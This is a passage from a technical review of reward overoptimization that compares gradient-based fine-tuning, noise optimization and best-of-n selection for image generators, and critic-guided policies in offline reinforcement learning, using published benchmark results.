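Truncation doesn't correct errors in the reward model either. *DiT-Air* (2025) describes backpropagation from HPSv2 through half of a 50-step chain. HPSv2 still gave very high scores to some poor images, and the developers had to stop training early.

### Twelve times the speed, the same loss of diversity

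The finite-difference method and FlowGRPO both use only reward values, but they raise the proxy reward at very different speeds. McAllister and colleagues report that finite differences crossed a chosen reward level 19 times faster than FlowGRPO in GPU hours. FlowGRPO's code has a large overhead, and the paper's timings per epoch imply a ratio of about 11 without it. With 10 sampling steps instead of 40, the reported ratio was 5. An optimizer can therefore become much faster without access to the reward gradient.

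The two methods had lost about the same amount of diversity when they reached the same proxy reward. On this measure, they followed one curve at different speeds, like the earlier hypothetical runs A and B. The trade-off between diversity and alignment was also similar when McAllister and colleagues added a KL penalty, although finite differences would need a smaller penalty weight to get its best result.

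McAllister and colleagues judged by eye that finite-difference images were best at around epoch 200, while FlowGRPO images improved slowly until about epoch 500. The finite-difference run had matched FlowGRPO's epoch-830 reward by epoch 70, about 12 times as fast, but its image quality peaked only 2.5 times as early. If its reward was still rising between epochs 70 and 200, its image quality peaked at a higher proxy reward than FlowGRPO's did.

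The two methods' late failures also looked different. FlowGRPO produced vertical stripes at epoch 600 and strong horizontal ones at epoch 830 that were gone by epoch 835. At epochs 670 and 1,000, it turned most prompts into simple cartoons, an example of the style drift described earlier. Finite differences never produced the grid patterns, but the colours became steadily more saturated and the images less varied. Eventually the PickScore for finite differences fell as well, so part of this decline was visible in the proxy.

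Lee and colleagues provide a weaker check on whether faster training leads to more reward hacking. They improved two methods that use reward gradients and two that use only reward values, and published images from successive checkpoints for most of the four. They present the images as evidence that the higher rewards did not come from exploiting the reward model more aggressively. They don't claim that the improvements protect against reward hacking, and images chosen to illustrate a method can't show when overoptimization begins.

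### Policy gradient against backpropagation in distillation

Tighkhorshid and colleagues compared PPO with direct backpropagation on step distillation, in which a generator is trained to produce in a few steps what the original produces in many. Their method, ReDiF, runs both generators from the same noise and rewards the few-step student when its final image is similar to the original's. One version of the reward measures similarity with CLIP alone, and the other uses four measures, including CLIP. Neither version includes FID, so FID can serve as the held-out measure. The table gives the average and standard deviation of FID over seeds.

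| Task | Reward | FID before training | Backpropagation | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels, 8 steps | CLIP | 35.04 | 21.72 ± 1.33 | 18.84 ± 2.01 |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels, 8 steps | Four measures | 35.04 | 19.76 ± 0.24 | 18.60 ± 1.63 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 on COCO, 5 steps | CLIP | 31.45 | 31.82 ± 0.24 | 27.42 ± 0.84 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 on COCO, 5 steps | Four measures | 31.45 | 29.56 ± 0.57 | 26.36 ± 0.78 |

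PPO had the better average in all four comparisons. On ImageNet with four measures, the gap was smaller than PPO's spread between seeds. The COCO gaps were several times the spread, and backpropagation with the CLIP reward didn't improve on the untrained student. PPO also had better coverage (the share of real images with a generated image nearby) in every comparison. On COCO with four measures, backpropagation had slightly better recall, which also measures diversity.

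Both methods used the same reward, starting weights, batch size and number of training epochs, but the backpropagation runs also used a deterministic chain and a truncated backward pass, which remain confounds. Truncation could be especially harmful when a student generates the image in only five or eight steps.

On ImageNet, backpropagation used a learning rate of 0.0001 and PPO used 0.0003, and PPO also had a KL penalty. COCO is the cleaner comparison because the learning rates matched and PPO had no KL penalty, and the gap was larger there. The evaluation put PPO at a disadvantage by using a noise-free sampler, since PPO had trained with sampling noise.

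The results don't include the reward each backpropagation run reached, so backpropagation's worse FID could reflect either overoptimization or slow learning. The researchers also used held-out FID to choose one training length per task and evaluated every method at its last checkpoint. If backpropagation's FID started getting worse before then, the table understates the method's best result.

Changes within PPO mattered more than the choice between PPO and backpropagation. With four measures on ImageNet, PPO with a loose clipping range gave an FID of 20.01 when it trained a small adapter and 29.78 when it trained all the weights. Replacing the four measures with only DINOv3, an image-recognition network, raised PPO's FID to 33.11, with a large spread between seeds. A gap of one to four points between optimizers could easily depend on choices like these.

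PPO overoptimized too. In 20-epoch runs on COCO prompts, the similarity rewards reached their maximum between epochs 12 and 17, then stayed high or kept rising while the images did not improve. One run that was continued to 50 epochs produced structured artifacts by epoch 35, and the reward did not penalize them. The researchers therefore advise against using the reward to decide when to stop training.

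An image-recognition network compresses an image into far fewer numbers than the image has pixels, so many small changes to the image leave those numbers, and therefore the reward, unchanged to first order. Tighkhorshid and colleagues suggest as an explanation that the student drifts in the directions of these changes once it has matched the teacher in the other directions.

This kind of drift should affect policy gradients more than pathwise ones. The reward gradient is zero along directions that don't affect the score, so only the noise in a policy gradient pushes along them. Pathwise training is more vulnerable to directions in which the score rises steeply but people see no improvement. Shared weights make this distinction less sharp, because an update that helps one image can change others in unintended ways.

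### Smoothing the reward slope

Kim and Sim changed the reward slope itself. They compare reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny change to an image makes a classifier confidently wrong. Their hypothesis is that a reward model is least reliable where its score changes sharply. They measure sharpness by taking one step of length $\rho$ down the slope:

$$S=\hat r(x)-\hat r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla\hat r(x)}{\lVert\nabla\hat r(x)\rVert}\right).$$

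To first order, sharpness is $\rho$ times the length of the reward gradient. When Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on HPSv2 with DRaFT, sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. These correlations don't establish cause, since any quantity that rose steadily during training while the held-out scores fell would also correlate negatively with them.

The intervention is more informative. Before each update, it moves the image a short distance in the direction that lowers its reward and computes the reward gradient there. It does the same with the generator's weights. This is meant to make the optimizer follow only improvements that remain after a small worst-case change.

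The slope at one nearby point can differ from the average slope. On the earlier rippled reward, $\hat r=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$, the slope is 11 at zero and −7.4 after a backward step of 0.01, while the average slope is 1. Kim and Sim chose a single step for efficiency and mention Gaussian averaging as a possible improvement.

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The score before each arrow is from ordinary training, and the score after it is from smoothed training. HPSv2.1 scores are on a scale 100 times larger than in the earlier table. The scores for trained models come from the ablation in the extended version of *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*. A few differ from the main results, which list an ImageReward of 1.452 for smoothed DRTune, although the accompanying text also gives 0.903.

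| Method | HPSv2.1 (proxy) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 → 32.02 | 20.35 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.932 |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 0.903 |

Smoothing raised both the held-out scores and the proxy. Across the nine models in the table, the proxy and ImageReward have a correlation of 0.99, so most of the smoothed models seem to be further along roughly the same curve of held-out reward against proxy reward, as better optimization would produce. If smoothing mainly stopped the generator from exploiting the scorer, the proxy gain should shrink, or at least the held-out reward should be higher at the same proxy reward. AlignProp, which has the longest chains on average, gained most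 from smoothing.

In the ablation, DRTune also reached nearly the same proxy reward with smoothing of the weights alone (an HPSv2.1 score of 34.81) as without smoothing (34.93). With smoothing, ImageReward was 0.011 higher and PickScore was 0.08 lower, so there is no clear sign that smoothing the weights improves the other scores at a given proxy reward.

On Stable Diffusion 3, ordinary ReFL and DRTune raised HPSv2.1 but lowered PickScore from 22.40 to 22.37 and 22.33, respectively, a mild form of overoptimization. With smoothing, both methods reached a PickScore of 22.41 and a higher HPSv2.1 score than without it. These results are some evidence for Kim and Sim's hypothesis, but the PickScore differences are under a tenth of a point and are reported without the variation between seeds.

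Smoothing doesn't work simply by keeping the generator close to where it started. With smoothing, the FID between images from the original and trained generators fell from 76.36 to 48.70 for ReFL but rose from 88.82 to 92.92 for DRTune. Human raters preferred the smoothed models in 57% to 65% of comparisons for visual quality and in 57% to 68% for text. The study had only 17 raters, and Kim and Sim say it is too small for definite conclusions.

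The experiment did not include a policy gradient trained on the same scorer, so it can't show whether sharp rewards harm pathwise optimizers more than policy gradients. Sharpness is probably a problem for both, since Ackermann and colleagues improved policy-gradient training of language models by steering it away from sharp peaks.

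## Choosing or optimizing the noise of a fixed generator

Fine-tuning changes weights that all images share, so it is hard to tell how much of the overoptimization comes from the reward gradient itself. With the weights frozen, only the random noise from which the generator makes each image can vary. Best-of-n draws several noise samples and keeps the one whose image scores highest, while gradient ascent starts from one sample and adjusts it to raise the score. Both can use the same generator and reward model, so this is the most direct comparison between selection and a reward gradient.

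### Two ways to find a better noise

Write $M(z)$ for the image that the frozen generator makes from noise $z$. Best-of-n scores $M(z)$ for $n$ independent Gaussian noises, while gradient ascent repeats the step

$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\,\nabla_z\,\hat r\big(c,M(z)\big).$$

Each step takes one reward call, plus a backward pass through the reward model and the denoising chain. The steps have to run one after another, whereas the $n$ candidates can run in parallel.

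Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023) introduced DOODL, the first method of this kind for diffusion models, in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*. They point out that changing pixels directly can satisfy a classifier without visibly changing the picture. If the change has to pass through the generator, the result should be the kind of image the generator was trained to produce. But this depends on the noise still resembling the noise the generator was trained on.

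### Where Gaussian noise concentrates

A vector of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers has an average squared length of $d$, so its length is close to $\sqrt d$, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large $d$ is. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, so a 512-by-512 image starts from a vector of 16,384 numbers, and the length of that vector is nearly always between 126 and 130. The all-zeros vector has the highest probability density, but random sampling practically never comes near it.

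Gradient ascent can move the noise off this thin shell, while best-of-n practically can't, because every candidate is an ordinary draw. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a black duck and optimized the noise for brightness. After about 20 gradient steps the duck looked blue, and after 50 it was white. They attribute this to noise that almost never appeared in training, on which the network's errors may be large. When they fed in all zeros, the picture showed nothing recognizable.

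Three regularizers try to prevent this. DOODL rescales the noise to its original length after every step. ReNO, a later method from Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, adds a small multiple of

$$K(z)=(d-1)\log\lVert z\rVert-\tfrac12\lVert z\rVert^2$$

to the reward. This is the log-likelihood of the noise's length, up to a constant, and it peaks at $\lVert z\rVert=\sqrt{d-1}$.

The right length isn't enough, though. Tang and colleagues copied one block of Gaussian numbers four times to fill the noise array. The result has a normal length, but the picture was poor. Their own method, direct noise optimization (DNO), therefore cuts the noise into $m$ short vectors $z_i$ of length $k=2$ and measures

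$$M_1=\Big\lVert\frac1m\sum_i z_i\Big\rVert,\qquad M_2=\Big\lVert\frac1m\sum_i z_iz_i^{\top}-I\Big\rVert.$$

Standard inequalities bound the probability that random noise would give values this large. For the mean, the bound is $2\exp(-mM_1^2/2k)$, capped at 1. To detect repeated blocks, DNO averages the logarithms of the two bounds over random reorderings of the noise, then adds these averages to the reward.

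These tests detect crude departures but can miss subtle ones. Suppose the reward model wrongly rewards one fixed, irregular pattern in the noise, and ascent moves the noise a distance of 16 along that pattern. The length rises from 128 to about 129. At the published weight of 0.01, ReNO's penalty for this is about 0.01 points, while ImageReward alone mostly ranges from −2 to 2. DOODL's rescaling restores the length but leaves the noise 15.9 along the pattern. The means and covariances of the short vectors barely change, so DNO's penalty stays near zero. Yet a random draw would land that far along a given direction only about once in $10^{57}$ tries. If ascent had instead raised every number by 0.125, the distance would be the same, but DNO's bound on the mean would drop to $2e^{-64}$.

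Tang and colleagues also distinguish reward hacking that pushes outputs outside the generator's usual range from hacking that exploits a shortcut within that range. Noise regularizers address only the first kind, and best-of-n is vulnerable to the second.

### DOODL and ReNO on scores they did not optimize

Wallace and colleagues used a CLIP model trained on one dataset as the proxy and a CLIP model from OpenAI as the held-out scorer. On two categories of difficult prompts, DOODL's held-out score was 3.1% and 2.6% higher than that of ordinary classifier guidance, which nudges each denoising step using a rough prediction of the final picture. Human raters also found that DOODL's images matched the prompts more often. In a separate test with the aesthetic score as proxy, raters preferred DOODL's image to the original in 58% of comparisons and the original in 31%. The comparison with ordinary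 guidance was nearly tied, at 48% to 45%. DOODL was more prone to warping the content, which raters would probably dislike.

DOODL differentiates through 50 denoising steps. ReNO uses single-step generators, which avoids the long backward chain that caused so much harm in the fine-tuning experiments. Eyring and colleagues used CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, as the proxy for both methods. The held-out scores come from T2I-CompBench, in which a question-answering model checks whether objects have the colours, shapes and textures specified in the prompt.

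| | CLIPScore (proxy) | Colour | Shape | Texture | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.261 | 33.4 | 52.4 | 63.4 | – |
| with DOODL | 0.289 | 38.5 | 51.6 | 64.6 | 20 minutes |
| SD-Turbo | 0.362 | 60.4 | 48.5 | 61.8 | – |
| with ReNO | 0.483 | 70.1 | 66.9 | 79.6 | 10 seconds |

ReNO gained about four times as much proxy reward and far more on the held-out scores. The generators differ, so chain length isn't the only possible cause, but the result fits earlier evidence that backpropagating through long chains optimizes poorly, regardless of the reward model's flaws.

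ReNO takes 50 gradient steps, calling each reward model once per step, and returns the best-scoring image it generated along the way. Eyring and colleagues stop at 50 steps because they expect the true optimum to be an adversarial image. Their tests with different proxies on SD-Turbo show a mild trade-off even at 50 steps.

| Proxy | Colour | Texture | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 0.569 | 5.647 |
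| CLIPScore | 0.663 | 0.662 | 5.475 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 0.733 | 5.611 |
| HPSv2 | 0.644 | 0.686 | 5.752 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 0.624 | 5.711 |
| All four | 0.783 | 0.747 | 5.704 |

The aesthetic score fell when CLIPScore or ImageReward was the only proxy. ImageReward's large lead on colour and texture needs some caution, because ImageReward and the benchmark's question-answering model both build on the BLIP network. GenEval, which uses an object detector, is a more independent check. The full method raised SD-Turbo's GenEval score from 0.49 to 0.62.

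Eyring and colleagues also left out one reward at a time during optimization and used it to score the results. For SD-Turbo, the held-out ImageReward rose from 0.552 to 1.243 and improved on 90% of images, while the held-out CLIPScore rose from 0.353 to 0.386 and improved on 80%. In a user study, ReNO's images won up to 77% of comparisons against plain SD-Turbo. Optimizing the aesthetic score raised it but didn't always make the images look better.

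Optimizing the noise made the images more varied, whereas fine-tuning usually makes them less varied. Over 50 images per prompt, the average similarity measured by the recognition network DINO fell from 0.770 to 0.712. I expect the design to give at least some protection against lost diversity, because each run starts from a different noise, stays fairly near it, and changes no weights that the other images depend on.

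Eyring and colleagues also list scores for ImageSelect, which generates several images with the same SD-Turbo and keeps the best. ImageSelect achieved 74% of ReNO's gain on colour, 61% on shape and 69% on texture. Their table doesn't give the number of candidates or the proxy reward each method reached, so ReNO's larger gains may only reflect harder optimization.

### Gradient ascent against best-of-n on the clock

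Tang and colleagues timed the two approaches on Stable Diffusion 1.5. DNO tuned both the starting noise and the fresh noise its sampler adds at each of 50 steps, over 800,000 numbers in total. This raised the proxy score faster than tuning only the starting noise. Each column below comes from separate runs that used that column's score as the proxy.

| Method | Time per image | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
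|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 2 seconds | 5.367 | 0.278 | 21.11 |
| Best-of-n | 10 minutes | 6.531 | 0.298 | 22.09 |
| DNO | 1 minute | 5.754 | 0.285 | 21.25 |
| DNO | 3 minutes | 7.202 | 0.303 | 23.17 |
| DNO | about 5 minutes | 8.587 | 0.324 | 25.13 |

At two seconds per image, ten minutes allows roughly 300 candidates. If the scores are Gaussian, the best of 300 should be 2.9 standard deviations above average, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.40 for the aesthetic score. DNO's longest run gained about 8 standard deviations. Best-of-n would need roughly $10^{15}$ images to match that, and real scores may not reach that high at all.

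By the same arithmetic, best-of-n should beat DNO in short runs. One minute allows 30 candidates, the best of which should score around 6.2, while DNO scores 5.754. DNO overtakes best-of-n between one and three minutes, or sooner if the denoising chain is shorter. With 20 denoising steps, DNO reached 6.773 in one minute, while best-of-n should reach about 6.3.

DNO also needs few reward calls. When Clark and colleagues ran DOODL, each gradient step took about as long as generating three images. At that rate, around 50 calls fit in five minutes, compared with 300 for best-of-n.

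None of these figures is a held-out score, but Tang and colleagues did track the two other scorers during each DNO run. When DNO optimized the aesthetic score as the proxy without a regularizer, HPSv2 and PickScore declined during the run. The regularizer prevented this decline and had no significant effect on how fast the aesthetic score rose, so it improved the held-out scores at a given aesthetic score instead of just slowing the run. They don't report held-out scores for best-of-n, so we can't tell whether DNO's images were better or worse than selected ones at the same proxy reward.

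They also replaced the reward gradient with an estimate computed from reward values. Their best estimator compares the rewards of images made from slightly different noises, much like McAllister and colleagues' finite differences, then backpropagates the result through the generator. Optimizing with the true gradient took substantially fewer steps to raise the aesthetic score. They cut the learning rate tenfold for the estimated gradient because training could otherwise diverge, which may explain part of the gap.

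### Selection with a second scorer

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on held-out quality under selection in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*. They searched for good noises for FLUX.1-dev on 200 prompts, with a budget of 2,880 network evaluations per image, enough for best-of-96 at 30 evaluations per candidate. They compared best-of-96 with a gradient-free local search that repeatedly tries two noises near the current one and moves to the one with the higher reward. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, graded the images from 0 to 100.

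| Proxy | Search | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | Best-of-96 | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| Aesthetic score | Local | 6.33 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 85.90 |
| CLIPScore | Best-of-96 | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| CLIPScore | Local | 5.72 | 0.81 | 1.16 | 85.48 |
| ImageReward | Best-of-96 | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
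| ImageReward | Local | 5.79 | 0.73 | 1.50 | 86.22 |

Selecting for either the aesthetic score or CLIPScore lowered the other, which Ma and colleagues call verifier hacking. The losses were only about 2 to 3%, and the overall grade rose every time. They argue that selection can't cause the collapse seen in fine-tuned models, because every image still comes from the original distribution. Selecting for a narrow proxy can still lower scores on a narrow task. On T2I-CompBench, selecting for the aesthetic score cut the texture score from 0.629 to 0.583, while selecting for ImageReward raised it to 0.736. The highest overall grade, 88.18, came from ranking candidates by all three scorers together.

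Ma and colleagues proposed local search partly to limit verifier hacking, and *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation* (2025) adopts it for that reason. The table gives this little support. Local search reached slightly less proxy reward than best-of-96 and a slightly lower grade with every proxy, as it would if it had optimized the proxy less but the relation between proxy reward and grade were much the same. The case is stronger on ImageNet, where best-of-n with a classifier as proxy reduced the variety of the images and local search lessened that reduction. Ma and colleagues also tried true gradients there and found no significant advantage over local search, even though gradients took more computation. DNO, by contrast, had a large lead over selection, and differences in reward, generator and budget could all contribute to the discrepancy.

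The choice of scorer matters at larger $n$ too. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) used best-of-195 with several scorers on Infinity-2B, a generator that builds each image from coarse to fine scales instead of denoising it. For prompts that combine several objects and attributes, ImageReward and the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision gave the best results and the least verifier hacking.

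### An early comparison with fine-tuned models

In 2023, Clark and colleagues compared selection, noise optimization and fine-tuning on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with HPSv2 as the proxy reward. For noise optimization they used a version of DOODL that took 20 Adam steps and made generation about 60 times slower. They show the DOODL and best-of-16 results only as bars, but Tang's figures allow a rough estimate of the best-of-16 gain. If one standard deviation of HPSv2 is about 0.007, best-of-16 should gain around 0.012. The best fine-tuned model, DRaFT-LV, gained 0.084.

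The DRaFT runs generated 160,000 images during fine-tuning, after which each new picture takes the same compute as before. If compute is measured only by the number of images generated, DRaFT uses less in total than DOODL after about 2,700 delivered pictures and less than best-of-16 after about 11,000. The chart has no held-out score for best-of-16 or DOODL, so it ranks the methods only by how well they raise the proxy.

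### A divergence for one optimized noise

Best-of-n has its usual formula, which gives 4.7 nats for $n=300$. A single optimized noise has no useful KL divergence, because a distribution that always returns one point is infinitely far from a Gaussian. Blurring the point doesn't help. A narrow Gaussian cloud of width $s$ around a noise of length $\sqrt d$ has a divergence of

$$d\left(\frac{s^2}{2}-\log s\right),$$

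or about 75,000 nats for $d=16{,}384$ and $s=0.01$. The answer depends on the arbitrary width, and an ordinary, unoptimized noise gets exactly the same number.

The divergence makes sense only for the whole procedure, including the random start. Tang and colleagues take this view when they treat $t$ gradient steps as a function $g$ that turns each starting noise into a final one. They prove that the average reward of the resulting distribution rises with every step, as long as the reward is smooth, the steps are small enough and the gradient hasn't vanished. If $g$ is invertible, the divergence of the final noises from the original Gaussian is

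$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb E\left[\tfrac12\big(\lVert g(z)\rVert^2-\lVert z\rVert^2\big)-\log\left|\det\frac{\partial g}{\partial z}\right|\right].$$

Like the path KL, this is an upper bound on the divergence of the images.

When the reward is linear in the noise, gradient ascent shifts every starting noise by the same amount. A shift of length 16 gives a KL divergence of $16^2/2 = 128$ nats from the original noise distribution. The result is exactly the exponentially tilted distribution, which has the smallest divergence possible for its average reward. When the reward has a peak, runs from different starts converge on it. The Jacobian determinant of the map from starting noise to final noise then shrinks toward zero, and the divergence grows without limit even though the reward has stopped rising. For a real generator, the Jacobian has at least 16,384 rows and columns, so computing the divergence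 from its determinant is impractical.

Instead of KL divergence, experimenters have used the length of the noise vector, DNO's probability bounds, other scorers and running time. The proxy gain also gives a lower bound on the KL divergence, because raising the mean of a Gaussian score by $b$ standard deviations takes at least $b^2/2$ nats, the amount that tilting uses. By this bound, DNO's aesthetic gain after three minutes needs at least 10 nats, and its gain after about five minutes needs at least 32. Both figures assume that the scores stay Gaussian far beyond the highest one best-of-300 reached.

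Comparing the two methods at equal proxy reward avoids the problem. An experimenter could stop each DNO run when its aesthetic score reaches 6.53, the average for best-of-n, and have people or an unrelated scorer compare the resulting images with those from best-of-n.

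## Control and design tasks where the true score can be computed

In simulated control tasks and some design tasks, a simulator or a table of laboratory measurements supplies the held-out reward, so experimenters can test every optimizer the same way without a second learned scorer. The drawbacks are that these tasks involve no human preferences, their generators are far smaller than image or language models, and experimenters seldom measure divergence in nats.

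### A learned critic in place of a reward model

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from a fixed log of past behaviour. Each entry records a state $s$ (such as the robot's joint positions), an action $a$ (such as the forces on its motors), the immediate reward and the next state. Developers fit a network called a critic, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. They look for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that the critic scores highly. The critic's score is the proxy reward, and the total reward the policy earns in the simulator is the held-out reward.

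A policy's actual return can differ from the critic's estimate even when the critic is accurate. Some critics estimate the return from taking action $a$ and then behaving as in the log, so a policy that improves every action can earn more than the critic predicts. A policy can also fail because it reaches states the log doesn't cover. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, trained policies further in the simulator and compared their actions with an expert's. In many tasks, the policies improved on the states they visited but not on logged states. A low return is therefore weaker evidence of overoptimization than a falling gold score is in a language model.

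### One critic, three ways to choose actions

Park and colleagues trained each critic first, froze it, and then built policies from it in three ways. The pathwise method maximizes

$$Q\big(s,\mu(s)\big)+\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the policy's average action and $a$ is the logged one. The gradient of $Q$ with respect to the action flows into the policy's weights, while the other term is a cloning penalty that favours imitation. Since the policy has a fixed variance of 1, the penalty amounts to half the squared distance between $\mu(s)$ and $a$. If the logged actions in a state average $\bar a$ and the critic has a steady slope $g$ around them, the best choice is

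$$\mu(s)=\bar a+\frac{g}{\alpha}.$$

Dividing $\alpha$ by ten lets the policy follow the critic ten times as far from the log.

Best-of-n selects among $n$ actions from a policy that imitates the log. Weighted cloning imitates the logged actions but gives more weight to those with high critic scores.

The table shows true scores, averaged over eight random seeds and over different amounts of training data for the critic and the policy. Scales differ between tasks. IQL, SARSA and CRL are ways of training the critic. The right half uses CRL for the tasks marked with an asterisk and SARSA for the rest.

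| Task | Gradient, IQL | Best-of-n, IQL | Weighted, IQL | Gradient, SARSA/CRL | Best-of-n, SARSA/CRL | Weighted, SARSA/CRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze, any goal* | 58 | 58 | 51 | 58 | 51 | 37 |
| Ant maze, one goal | 17 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen robot arm | 86 | 75 | 80 | 83 | 73 | 79 |
| Walker, exploratory data | 191 | 140 | 99 | 193 | 125 | 94 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 101 | 77 | 71 | 131 | 89 | 78 |
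| Hopper | 52 | 43 | 53 | 61 | 50 | 56 |
| Walker2d | 81 | 68 | 73 | 84 | 81 | 79 |
| Object rearranging from images* | 20 | 14 | 23 | 16 | 15 | 13 |

The gradient method beat best-of-n in 13 of the 16 settings, tied in two and lost in one. Its largest leads came on the two tasks with exploratory data, which cover a wide variety of states and actions. A critic trained on such data should be accurate over a wider range, so following its gradient should be safer. Best-of-n is also at a disadvantage on these tasks because it selects from a policy that imitates the data, and most of the logged actions aren't good. With a Gaussian imitation policy and a linear critic, the best of 64 draws raises the critic score by only about 2.3 standard deviations, a limit that doesn't apply to gradient steps.

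These results compare each method's best performance, not how soon it overoptimizes. For each amount of data, the experimenters tried four penalty weights for the gradient method and three values of $n$ (1, 16 and 64) for best-of-$n$, then kept the setting with the best true return for each method. Best-of-1 is plain imitation, so only $n = 16$ and $n = 64$ involved any selection. The results don't include the critic's scores for the chosen actions, which are needed to plot proxy score against held-out score.

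The useful penalty varied widely. The weights tried ran from 0 to 1 for the exploratory data and from 10 to 300 for the kitchen arm. In the ant maze with any goal, the return depended mainly on how much data the critic had when the penalty was weak, and on how much the policy had when it was strong. A weight of 1 did well across the whole range, even with only 100,000 logged steps. Clipping actions to the permitted range before scoring them also proved important in some tasks.

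They then tried following the critic's slope without retraining the policy. At each moment in the simulation, the policy proposes an action, and a single gradient step adjusts it:

$$a\leftarrow a+\beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

This method is similar to optimizing the noise of a frozen image generator, but it applies to control and adjusts the output directly. It beat both the unadjusted policy and best-of-16 in many of the eight tasks. The right distance to move the output again depended on the task, with step sizes ranging from 0.0003 for the kitchen arm to 1 for the exploratory data.

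### Flow policies and the long chain

A Gaussian policy can't represent logged data in which several quite different actions are good in the same state. Newer policies therefore generate actions the way image models generate pictures, by transforming noise over several steps. Backpropagating from the critic through those steps causes the same trouble as it does in image models.

Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, avoid the chain by training two policies. One is a ten-step flow policy $\mu_\theta$ that only imitates the log. The other, $\mu_\omega$, turns noise $z$ into an action in one step and minimizes

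$$\mathbb E\big[-Q\big(s,\mu_\omega(s,z)\big)+\alpha\,\lVert\mu_\omega(s,z)-\mu_\theta(s,z)\rVert^2\big].$$

The critic's gradient passes through a single step, and the penalty keeps each action near the one imitation would produce from the same noise. The table gives average scores on ten groups of five simulated tasks from OGBench, a robotics benchmark.

| Task group | One-step gradient | Gradient through the whole flow | Best-of-n | Weighted cloning |
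|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze, large | 79 | 60 | 28 | 6 |
| Ant maze, giant | 9 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Humanoid maze, medium | 58 | 38 | 60 | 19 |
| Humanoid maze, large | 4 | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| Ant soccer | 60 | 16 | 33 | 12 |
| One cube | 96 | 79 | 79 | 81 |
| Two cubes | 29 | 15 | 14 | 5 |
| Scene | 56 | 45 | 30 | 30 |
| Puzzle, 3 by 3 | 30 | 14 | 19 | 6 |
| Puzzle, 4 by 4 | 17 | 13 | 25 | 1 |
| Average | 43.8 | 28.6 | 30.2 | 16.0 |

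On average, backpropagating through the whole flow did slightly worse than best-of-n, while the one-step gradient did far better than both. The two gradient methods share the same code, architecture and critic training, so the 15-point gap between them is good evidence that long chains themselves reduce performance. The comparison with best-of-n is less controlled, because best-of-n trains its critic by implicit Q-learning (IQL). Best-of-n also had a clear lead in the large humanoid maze and the 4-by-4 puzzle.

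In this experiment, the critic continues to train during optimization. Its training targets include its own scores for the actions the current policy would take next, so if the policy finds an action that the critic overrates, the error can spread to the values of earlier states. A reward model for images or text usually stays fixed during optimization, so its errors can't grow this way.

The squared-distance penalty is an upper bound on the squared Wasserstein distance between the two policies' actions, and converting it into nats requires further assumptions. Best-of-16 has a known divergence of 1.84 nats per action, which adds up to roughly 1,800 nats over an episode of 1,000 actions. A divergence budget for control would therefore have to specify whether it applies per action or per episode.

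Three papers from 2026 consider where the optimizer should measure the critic's slope. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an earlier method, QFQL, measures it at partly denoised actions, although the critic's training data contain only finished ones. *FlowRL* (2026), a survey of diffusion policies, also describes the raw action gradient as biased at intermediate steps. *Behavior-Flow Q-Gradient Transport* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) instead carries the critic's slope along a flow fitted to the log and trains a one-step policy on the result. This policy needs only one sample per action, whereas earlier methods relied on best-of-n. On 30 OGBench tasks, it outperformed earlier one-step methods, and on the hard tasks it was comparable to strong multi-step policies.

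However, best-of-n remains a standard option. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) tests its critics with four ways of choosing actions, including best-of-16 and the one-step gradient policy. *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also pairs its critic with both sampling-based and gradient-based methods.

Almost all of these gradient methods restrain the policy. *Simple Flow Gradient* (2026) lists the restraints in recent work: cloning losses, distillation from a pretrained policy, proximity penalties, training on successful episodes, and hard limits on the distance from the pretrained policy. *QF3* (2026), a method for agents that keep collecting data, clips the critic's correction so that updates stay near actions already in the data, much as a trust region would. So when gradient methods beat best-of-n on true return, they usually use a restraint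 that experimenters have tuned for the task.

### Designs from past records

*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) forbids using the true score to tune anything. It gives each method a file of past designs with their scores, but withholds many of the best ones. The method fits a model $\hat r$ to the file, optimizes designs against it, and submits 128 of them. It cannot query the oracle for more scores, as SQDF's black-box test allowed.

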